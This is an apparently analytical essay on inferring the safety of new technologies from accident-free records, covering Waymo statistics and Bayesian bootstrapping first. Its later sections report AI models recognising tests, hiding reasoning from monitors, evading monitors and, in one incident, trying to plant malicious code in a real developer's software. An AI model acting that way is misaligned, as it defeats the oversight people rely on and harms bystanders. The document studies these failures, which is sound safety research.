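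Ten years later, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, has driven almost the shorter distance. It runs taxis without a human driver, and says they had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in the first million driverless miles. A million miles was too little to show much, since Americans drive about 530,000 miles between police-reported crashes, according to the estimate used in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017). Over the 7.14 million miles driven by October 2023, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers.

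| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The counts in the table follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and they include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

Robotaxi and human crash rates per mile can't be compared fairly without adjustment, because robotaxi companies have had to report even very slight contacts to the federal road safety regulator, while human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour. Waymo therefore compares crashes of similar severity. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, leaves out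 freeways, and weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, also matches vehicle types, road types and locations.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They judged 22% of the 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles to be definitely or possibly reportable. Waymo vehicles operating without a human driver had such crashes at a rate 68% lower than human drivers did in the same areas and years.

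The city figures vary more. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures are compatible because they cover different years and kinds of crash, and Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area. The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on how it is measured.

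Both methods leave gaps. The IIHS study leaves out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt, and Quartz (2026) adds that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. The results also apply only to Waymo, which publishes its mileage while its competitors publish little or none. Serious accidents ended the self-driving programmes of two other companies, Uber and Cruise.

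The risk of death is the hardest to measure. Waymo's comparison table includes deaths only within the category "serious injury or worse". Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, but Waymo's driverless cars covered only about 50 million miles in that time. A fleet with the 2013 national fatality rate for human drivers would have a 58% chance of driving that far without a death. Over 271 million miles, the same fleet would be expected to have about three deaths, but there would still be about a one in five chance of it having one or none. These comparisons are rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

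Cars with 95% fewer serious crashes probably don't kill more people, but that inference assumes that deaths and serious injuries are related in much the same way for software as for people. Software could have a rare, deadly fault that no human driver has. In smaller samples, serious injuries are also too rare to support a firm conclusion. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's figures for 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, which show a statistically significant 94% reduction in airbag crashes. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have a 30% chance of having none.

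Waymo built up this record by withdrawing its human safety drivers in stages. By 2020, its cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, nearly all with a person ready to take over, and more than 10 billion in simulation. That year they drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, and in 2024 they drove 20.9 million there. Driverless miles rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024 in San Francisco, and from 140,000 in 2023 to 5.03 million in 2024 in Los Angeles. Waymo also continued supervised driving, during which 25 of the 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes in the IIHS study occurred. Supervised miles are weaker evidence about driverless ones because the safety driver prevents some of the crashes.

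### Bootstrapping confidence

Waymo removed the drivers before it had driven 275 million miles, and each stretch of driving supported a decision to do more. In this process, called *bootstrapping*, a short record without accidents justifies a little more exposure, which produces a longer record, which justifies still more exposure.

How much a record without accidents proves depends on what people believed before the first run. A simple choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, after *n* clean runs, the probability that the next *m* are also clean is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1). After 1,000 clean runs, the next 100 have a 91% chance of all being clean, but the next 1,000 have only a 50% chance.

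A cautious operator might insist on a 95% probability of completing each step without a failure. Each new batch can then be only about a nineteenth as long as the record so far, or 52 runs after the first 1,000. Going from 1,000 runs to a million then takes about 135 steps, and the probability of completing all of them without a failure is 1 in 1,000. Limiting the risk of each step therefore does little to limit the risk of the whole programme, and the operator should expect a failure to stop it at some point.

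The uniform prior is too pessimistic for most engineered systems because it treats a failure rate of 50% as being as plausible as one of 0.1%, and gives no weight to the possibility that the design has no dangerous fault. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that this possibility explains how the certification of aircraft software works. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while a successful aircraft type may make 100 million or more. The tests cannot support a prediction over that whole lifetime, but combined with strong prior confidence in the software, they can support one for the first six months of a small fleet. Experience from those six months then supports a prediction for the next six, with a larger fleet.

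### The least favourable prior

This argument depends heavily on prior confidence, so it matters where the numbers come from. An engineer may have good grounds for saying "I am 90% sure this system has no dangerous fault", but rarely for saying how likely each possible failure rate is if the system does have one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* doesn't require the second statement. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed the approach from the premise that nobody can be certain of a safety claim.

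Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) apply it to staged deployment in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no dangerous fault, and the system has completed 1,000 runs without an accident. The probability that the next 5,000 runs will also be accident-free is as follows.

1. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% on a single failure rate. A high rate would probably have shown up already, and a very low one would do little damage in the next 5,000 runs. The worst rate lies between them, at about 1 in 2,700.
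2. A system with that rate had a 69% chance of surviving the first 1,000 runs. The clean record therefore raises the probability that the system is fault-free only from 90% to 93%.
3. A faulty system of this kind has a 16% chance of surviving the next 5,000 runs.
4. The overall probability of a clean future is 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.16, or 94%.

The uniform prior gives 17% for the same record and the same future. Nearly all the difference comes from the 90% that the assessor started with. Bishop and colleagues work out how much prior confidence an assessor needs in order to be 95% sure of further clean operation:

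| Further operation, as a multiple of the clean record | Prior confidence needed that there is no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

An assessor needs little prior confidence for a small extension of the record, but must already have been 95% sure for an extension to a hundred times the record, in which case the record adds almost nothing.

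The *confidence horizon* is the amount of future operation that meets the required confidence. It shrinks in calendar time as a fleet grows, because more vehicles drive the same number of miles sooner. With a horizon of five times past operation, a year of driving without accidents covers the next five years if the fleet stays the same size. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, that first year covers only about another year and a half. Doubling production after five years cuts the horizon at that point from 7.2 years to 5.8. A regulator could use this calculation to slow the fleet's growth whenever the horizon becomes too short to react to bad news.

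The weak point is still the prior, the probability assumed at the start that the system has no dangerous fault. Engineers were wrongly confident in the early Space Shuttle software, which turned out to have a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and in the control system that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial probability of no dangerous fault is plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as one on a driverless truck in a mine, but not for cars on public roads, where they use the method only for early test driving. The method also can't be used once the record includes an accident, because a single accident reduces the probability of a fault-free system to zero.

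Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, drop the assumption of perfection. Their assessor starts with some confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver, and wants to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as one. This takes 69 million fatality-free miles if the initial confidence is 90%, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, and 476 million if it is 10%.

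Raising confidence from 90% to 95% means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, so the driving has to improve them by a factor of only 2.1. Starting from 10%, it has to improve them by a factor of 171 to reach 95%. In the least favourable case, the alternative to a very safe car is one that is only just worse than a human driver, and telling the two apart takes many miles.

Strong prior confidence reduces the mileage needed when no one dies, but the requirement rises steeply once deaths occur. By the same formula, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 186 million fatality-free miles to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles. Zhao and colleagues find that one death raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles. With 43 deaths, which would be typical of a fleet 20% better than human drivers, confirming that performance takes 79 billion miles, about sixteen times the RAND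 estimate.

The amount of detail in the record also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail either by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. As long as the monitor makes no errors, the distinction doesn't affect the calculation. After one error, an assessor who knows only that something went wrong can regain 95% confidence with enough further operation without errors. In one of their cases, an assessor who has the same prior beliefs but knows which kind of error occurred can never regain it, because those beliefs allow for the possibility that an acceptable monitor would almost never fail in that way. The less detailed record therefore supports a more optimistic conclusion, even though both assessors make the most pessimistic assumptions their prior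 beliefs allow.

### When the software or the setting changes

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same, which requires the same system, used in the same way, in the same mix of conditions. A safe record from summer driving is poor evidence of safety on winter roads. Developers also update software frequently, so a long record usually combines evidence about many versions.

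Zhao and colleagues examine how much a car's safety record still counts as evidence after the car or its environment changes. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, just enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. The company now wants to operate it in a second city. If the assessor were certain that the second city is no more dangerous than the first, the car would need no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the car needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than twice the distance required in the first city. The same figures apply if the car stays in the first city but the company replaces its software.

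The assessor cannot reduce the last figure to 69 million miles by discarding the old record. Starting afresh with that distance would require 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver *in the new city*, and the assessor has only the weaker belief that the new city is probably no worse than the old one. Beyond a certain point, more accident-free miles in the first city can even increase the distance required in the second, because in the least favourable case they are evidence that the first city was exceptionally easy.

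Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a milder change. A car has driven through autumn and winter in one city and will now drive in spring and summer, when hazardous combinations of weather, light and traffic are less common. The assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 clean driving scenarios from before the change replace only about 120 after it. Given 200 clean scenarios in the new season, the whole old record raises confidence from 84% to about 90%. Further old evidence has almost no effect, because confidence is then limited by doubt about whether the new season is more dangerous.

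Waymo's driverless mileage in Los Angeles rose 36-fold in a year, much faster than the first year's 140,000 miles alone could have justified. The expansion made sense only if the record from Phoenix and San Francisco carried over to Los Angeles. Waymo's later results there suggest that it did, but the company had to decide to expand before it had them.

A repair after a failure is also a change, and many engineers would restart the count at zero once they had fixed the fault. This drops the failure from the record, so it is less strict than it seems. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites an older result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing.

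### Positive trust balance

If every update can invalidate most of the evidence, a company that drove hundreds of millions of test miles to prove its car safe before deployment might have to drive them again a few months later. Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept this objection in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. Instead of proof, they require a reasonable expectation, based on evidence, that the car will be at least as safe as a human driver. They acknowledge that it could still turn out to be less safe, so the developer must reduce that uncertainty with data collected after deployment.

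Koopman and Wagner attach four conditions. The developer must do as much analysis, simulation and testing as is practical, and follow any established engineering standards. After deployment, it must monitor the cars and correct problems without waiting for a pattern of crashes. It also needs a safety culture strong enough that people do these things even when they are inconvenient. Koopman and Wagner rule out launching with low standards on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs.

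Monitoring matters so much because rare events are so varied. Suppose there are 50 kinds of dangerous situation, each arising once in 100 million miles. A developer who collects 100 million miles of data will, on average, miss 18 of them. Together, those 18 will occur about once every 5.4 million miles after deployment. Even after the developer has tested everything it knows about, a large fleet of cars will still meet something new every few weeks.

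Studying near misses is the main way to learn faster than crashes accumulate. If near misses are 100 times as common as crashes, the same distance driven provides 100 times as many events to study. Using them to estimate the crash rate is riskier, because the ratio of near misses to crashes may change when the software changes. Zhao and colleagues make a similar objection to extrapolating from *disengagements*, when a human driver takes over. They consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning, but not for decisions about safety.

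Positive trust balance is a sensible answer to the problem of cost, and it is close to what careful developers would do anyway. But it makes much of the argument for safety depend on the developer's commitment to monitor and respond instead of on statistics that outsiders can check. Outsiders mostly can't check that commitment, so a regulator who accepts this approach needs access to the operating data, for the reasons given under premise 4.

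### Rare, very large losses

A record without accidents puts an upper bound on how often they are likely to happen, but whether a technology is worth using also depends on how bad they are. Suppose each use brings 1 unit of benefit and an accident does 1,000 units of harm. The technology is worthwhile if accidents occur less than once in 1,000 uses, which about 3,000 uses without an accident would show. If an accident does a billion units of harm, showing that the technology is worthwhile takes about 3 billion uses without an accident, and each use exposes people to the risk of that harm.

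Prior confidence helps less here than it does with ordinary accidents, because even a small doubt about the analysis accounts for most of the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an analysis that puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times the analysis's figure. A fairly short run of clean missions would make an error that large unlikely, but smaller errors take longer to rule out. In the least favourable case, the risk due to the doubt is about 0.04/*n* after *n* clean missions, so it takes some 400,000 of them to bring that risk down to 1 in 10 million.

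Such doubts are realistic. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of safety assessments that went badly wrong, even though highly critical systems undergo thorough and costly checks before anyone may operate them.

Very large losses also tend to violate the assumption that trials are independent. Two cars that each drive a mile on different streets provide two trials of an ordinary collision, but not of a fault that a software update would introduce into every car at once. The relevant exposure for that kind of failure is the number of updates, regardless of how many miles the cars drive between updates. By the rule of three, a hundred updates without such a fault show only that fewer than about 3% of updates introduce one.

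## What mitigations hide from the data

Every deployment under mitigations shares, to some degree, the weakness of Waymo's supervised miles. The accident record measures the risk that remains with the mitigations in place, but anyone deciding whether to lift a mitigation needs to know the risk without it. Premise 2 therefore requires both a long record and evidence of what would have happened without the mitigation.

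### How a mitigation masks a hazard

Suppose a technology is either dangerous or harmless, with even odds. Its developers run it without mitigations for long enough that a dangerous technology would cause one accident on average. The chance of seeing no accidents in that period is about 37% (e⁻¹) if the technology is dangerous and 100% if it is harmless. A clean record therefore lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 0.37 / 1.37, or about 27%.

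If a mitigation stops 99% of the accidents, a dangerous technology would cause only 0.01 accidents on average over the same exposure, so it has a 99% chance of a clean record. A clean record then lowers the probability of danger only from 50% to 0.99 / 1.99, or 49.7%. The developers have learned almost nothing about whether they still need the mitigation, and lowering the probability to 27% would take a hundred times as much use. Similarly, by the rule of three, *n* clean uses limit the residual rate to about 3/*n*, but the hazard only to about 300/*n*.

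More generally, if *k* is the number of accidents to expect from a dangerous technology, a clean record multiplies the odds of danger by e⁻ᵏ. A stronger mitigation or a shorter trial lowers *k*, which reduces both the expected harm and the evidence. As long as accidents are the only signal, people can learn about the hazard only by accepting some expected accidents. This is the exact form of the tension between premises 2 and 3.

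A mitigation that makes accidents milder rather than rarer hides little from the data. Helmets don't change how often cyclists fall, so a cycling club could still count the falls. In a pilot program meant to teach people something, limiting the damage from each accident is more useful than an equally protective measure that prevents accidents, provided that people still notice the milder ones.

Developers are often also unsure how well the mitigation works. Suppose it is equally likely to stop 99% of accidents or none. After a clean record over the original exposure, the probability that the technology is dangerous is 40%. After ten times that exposure, it is still 31%. The longer record has mainly ruled out a dangerous technology with a useless mitigation, so almost all of the remaining 31% is the case where the technology is dangerous and the mitigation works. Lifting the mitigation would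 do the most damage in that case.

### Barriers and sensors

If the mitigation records everything it stops, the harm it prevents still provides evidence. In the example, a dangerous technology would produce an average of 0.99 recorded stops and 0.01 accidents, or one event in total. If the developers find neither, the probability of danger falls to 27%, just as it would if they had seen no accidents without the mitigation, but they have accepted only a hundredth of the expected harm.

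A *barrier* prevents harm, and a *sensor* records harm or the events that lead to it. A fence around a reservoir is only a barrier, a camera is only a sensor, and a guard who keeps a logbook is both. An AI developer who removes dangerous material from a system's training data has built only a barrier, because afterwards there is nothing to record. A monitor, usually a second AI system that reviews what the first one does, can be both. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government body that tests advanced AI systems. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes how monitoring detects worrying behaviour and then triggers automatic safeguards or human review, but warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

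That warning matters because a log is informative only if people know roughly what the sensor misses. In UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. At those rates, a monitor that caught 1,000 attacks would have missed either two or about 300 others. Developers have no real attacks to test against before deployment, so they have to guess which rate is closer to the true one.

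### What can be learned behind a barrier

*Blocked attempts* are the most direct record. They show roughly how often people try to do what the barrier is meant to prevent, but not how many attempts would have ended in harm. Someone who asks a chatbot a forbidden question about a pathogen may be a student, and even a would-be attacker would need a correct answer, materials and skill.

Filters also block harmless events. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one AI model, explains that the company left Fable's filters broad enough to block some benign requests, as a safety margin. If a filter blocks 1,000 harmless requests and one dangerous one, the total is nearly useless as a measure of danger, since chance alone moves it up or down by about 30. Somebody has to read the blocked requests, or at least a random sample of them, to estimate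 how many were dangerous.

A *near miss* goes further than a blocked attempt because the harmful sequence starts before luck or a late intervention ends it. Near misses can reveal a lot quickly. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software. The attempt caused no real-world harm, but the institute investigated it as a serious incident.

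*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If the testers had counted only completed harm, they would have recorded none in 43 runs, and the rule of three would have put the rate of harm below 7%. Counting the near misses puts the rate of unsanctioned action at about 21%, but doesn't show how often such an action would end in damage. Anthropic treated this and similar incidents as evidence of greater risk, and in the September system card it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". People are often tempted to draw the opposite lesson, as NASA's managers did before the Challenger disaster, and assume that a system that has survived several near misses can survive more.

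The testers had switched off the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately given it internet access, which was their standard practice at the time. They did this to measure the hazard without mitigations, but it also exposed bystanders to the hazard. A laboratory test without mitigations is safe only if the laboratory contains the hazard.

Stored logs help because people can search them again after learning what to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a batch containing the fourth, which was logged in January 2026 but went unread until August, when staff found it while assembling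 records for METR, an independent evaluator. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million to a closer automated review, and found nothing else as severe.

Nuclear engineers have a more formal method for events that stop short of an accident. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied *accident precursors*, events at reactors in which some of the protection failed. Its analysts calculate the probability that the remaining protection would also have failed, damaging the core. Suppose five precursors occur in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a one in 1,000 chance of damaging the core. The estimated rate of core damage is then five per million reactor-years, even though no core was damaged.

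Precursors can also be specific enough to act on. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at 9% power and was not damaged. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence began at Three Mile Island, at nearly full power, and melted part of the core. But estimating the probability of an accident from its precursors requires a model of the remaining steps, and any errors in that model carry over to the estimate. Engineers have such a model for reactors, but nobody has anything comparable for most of the ways an AI system might cause harm. Precursors also reveal little about accidents that happen in a single step.

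In *shadow operation*, a measure decides and logs but does not act. A carmaker can install emergency-braking software that records when it would have braked while the driver stays in control, and then check those moments against what happened. Shadow operation helps with lifting a mitigation in two quite different ways, and only one of them is free of extra risk:

- The developers keep the old filter active and run a lighter one in shadow beside it. If the lighter filter agrees with the old one on 990 of 1,000 blocks, reviewers need to examine only the ten disagreements.
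- They put the old filter itself into shadow for some users. The log still records what it would have stopped, and now also what happened next. This provides the missing information about the hazard, but those users have lost their protection.

Shadow operation can't show what would have happened if the lighter filter had allowed an event that the old filter blocked. It also can't show how people would react to the lighter filter, because nobody has experienced its decisions.

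A *comparison group* uses the technology without the mitigation while everyone else keeps it, ideally with people assigned to the groups at random. This is the best way to separate the effect of a mitigation from everything else that changes over time. The ten similar lakes in Walters and Holling's example would allow such a comparison. For rare accidents, though, exempting 1% of use from a mitigation that stops 99% of accidents roughly doubles both the total expected harm and the evidence, so the developers still need about 50 times the original exposure to get the probability of danger down to 27%. The comparison also fails when harm spreads between the groups. If one exempted user of an AI system releases a computer worm, it infects both groups. And if attackers can find out who is exempt, they will target those users and make the hazard look worse than it is.

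Many developers relax mitigations only for people they trust. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1, only to vetted individuals and organisations. Developers can learn from these users what the system can do, how often it errs, and how much useful work the filters were preventing, but not what malicious users would do with it, because the vetting is meant to exclude them. A clean record among trusted users is therefore much stronger evidence for lifting a mitigation against accidents than for lifting one against misuse.

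### Why the counts drift from the hazard

Attackers respond to mitigations that they know about. Suppose a filter blocks 100 attempts in its first month and ten in its sixth. If fewer people now want to cause harm, the filter may have become unnecessary. If the filter deterred attackers, they may return once it is removed. If attackers found a route that the filter doesn't watch, the harm continues unrecorded. The count is the same in all three cases. A trial removal can distinguish these cases only if it lasts long enough for attackers to notice, so a short trial will tend to look safer than permanent removal would be.

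Early users also differ from later ones. They may be experts who volunteered, or staff whom a company has trained. Suppose careless users have ten times as many accidents as careful ones, and make up 2% of users in a pilot but 20% of the eventual market. The accident rate per user will then be about 2.4 times as high after full release, even if the technology doesn't change. Early users can instead be riskier than later ones, since the first users of a new AI system often include hobbyists who enjoy trying to break it. A developer can adjust for differences it has measured, such as age or profession, but it usually can't measure carelessness or malice.

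Some harm goes unrecorded, even when it is as visible as a car crash. If only one accident in ten is recorded, the clean record in the first example lowers the probability of danger only from 50% to 47.5%. A mitigation that stops 90% of accidents gives the same weak result, but with underreporting all the accidents still happen. Harm can also occur where the developer collects no data. An AI company can see the conversation in which someone drafts a fraudulent email, but the victim complains to a bank. Linking the two records is often the only way to measure such harm, which requires cooperation from people outside the company.

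### Systems that may recognise a test

All the measures so far assume that the technology behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Volkswagen's diesel cars violated this assumption because engineers had programmed them to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly only until it was over. An AI system can learn during training to distinguish a test from real use, without anyone intending it.

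UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Recent models can do harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when instructed to. In a simulated test, they also got past an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models did. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of runs in the institute's work, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The institute still finds monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long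 reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

The 96% figure could matter a great deal when inferring trustworthiness from good behaviour. Suppose an untrustworthy system would misbehave in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it never suspects a test, its chance of passing 100 test scenarios is about 1 in 38,000, so a clean result is close to proof of trustworthiness. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, its chance of passing all 100 is 67%, and someone who began with even odds should still think it 40% likely to be untrustworthy. About 2,600 clean scenarios would then be needed to provide as much evidence as 100 did in the first case. Suspicion of a test acts like a mitigation that prevents 96% of the misbehaviour during testing and none after release.

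This is the worst case, because a system that considers whether it is being tested may conclude that it isn't, or behave the same either way. There is less evidence on how often suspicion changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, automated reviewers with access to the model's internal workings judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic reported little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without knowing the direction of the change, readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look too safe or too dangerous.

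*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour when they faced comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective changed the results substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction if it was incorrect. The models with the largest gaps were those that most often guessed the objective wrongly. This suggests that a test can make a system look more dangerous than it is because the system has misunderstood the test's purpose.

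A small experiment on another company's models suggests the opposite. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, and added one line to the instructions saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment, so peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the two results together suggest that no fixed correction will turn test scores into predictions about real use, because the correction may differ between models, and even between versions a few months apart.

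Experts can disagree about why models' behavior improved. After the July incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in similar tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Earlier in the year, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by any of four models, but two of the four could distinguish evaluation from deployment. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

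Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model claims to think that nothing is real. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation, but when the researchers reran the situation in simulated copies, they found that its justifications for this belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. A failed test should therefore count for a lot, even though a passed one counts for less the better the system is at spotting tests.

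Evaluators mostly detect test awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, where it sometimes remarks that the situation looks artificial. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, expects this method to get worse, because more capable models should be better at concealing what they have noticed. This, like the wider decline that the AI Security Institute reports, would make logs look cleaner even if the models' behaviour hadn't changed. If each new model triggers fewer alarms than the last, evaluators can't tell from the count alone whether the models are improving or the monitoring is getting worse.

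Data from real use partly solves the problem, which favours deploying to learn. A system that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested should sooner or later misbehave in ordinary work, and Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between behaviour in tests and in ordinary work. But if a system behaves well in real use because it knows a monitor is present, no amount of monitored operation will reveal how it behaves after someone switches the monitor off.

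### Tests that wear out

Even a test that no system recognises as a test loses value if developers keep using it to decide what to fix. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by the researcher Sam Bowman, proposes a trial-and-error method for catching misaligned AI models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The developers train a model, run many different tests, look for the cause of any warning sign, go back to an earlier point in training and try again. Bowman concedes that each round selects to some extent for models that the tests fail to catch. A model that passes after many rounds may be sound, or it may be the first one whose faults the tests don't detect.

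Suppose the tests catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject a sound one. If half of all training attempts produce a sound model, a model that passes has a 9% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in ten does, the chance is 47%. Four failures in a row are about ten times as likely in the second case as in the first, so a run of failures should make developers trust the eventual pass less, even if the tests remain as accurate as before. The tests become less accurate if the developers' changes remove the symptom that a test looks for but not its cause.

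How quickly tests become unreliable when developers repeatedly retrain a model in response to the results depends, in Bowman's view, on the quality and diversity of the tests and on how likely misalignment was to begin with. With a full set of excellent tests, developers could plausibly repeat the cycle thousands of times and the tests would remain mostly reliable. With two or three tests, a dangerous model could pass after a handful of rounds. Developers can also reserve some tests that they never use to guide training. The same caution applies to monitors in a live deployment. If a company retrains its system whenever the monitor raises an alarm, a later period without alarms is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

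All of this concerns a fixed system. Today's large language models mostly stop learning before release, so the model that evaluators test is the model that people use until the next update. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if models kept adjusting their own weights as people used them. (Looking up a past conversation doesn't change the weights.) Suppose users often object when a coding assistant refuses a request, and most of those who object have a legitimate purpose. An assistant that learns from user satisfaction will gradually refuse less, for everyone. Its refusals will then be a weaker mitigation than the one evaluators tested, even though nobody attacked the assistant or decided to weaken them.

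Zhao and colleagues' calculations for a car with new software would then apply continuously, and old evidence would lose value after every batch of conversations. Constant testing would not fully solve this, because the system could also learn from the tests. The Oxford article suggests requiring a new evaluation once a system has drifted a set amount from its tested state, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned, but says that none of these ideas is fully developed. In January 2026 it judged that the most advanced models were not yet learning this way at scale.

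## Conditions for accepting the risk

Good data does not make a deployment acceptable, because somebody has to live with the harm while the data comes in. Premise 3 claims that this harm will be bearable. Anyone who relies on it should be able to show that the deployment meets six conditions:

1. The worst harm possible during the learning period has a limit.
2. Someone can undo the release.
3. The harm shows itself before exposure has grown large.
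4. No safer way of learning remains.
5. Someone is able and willing to stop.
6. The people exposed have agreed to it, or they receive fair protection and compensation.

Meeting one condition can partly make up for failing another. Nobody can retrieve a harmless dye from a river, but this hardly matters because the dye can only colour the water. The hardest cases are technologies that have no limit on the harm they could do and can't be withdrawn once released.

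### Limits and ways back

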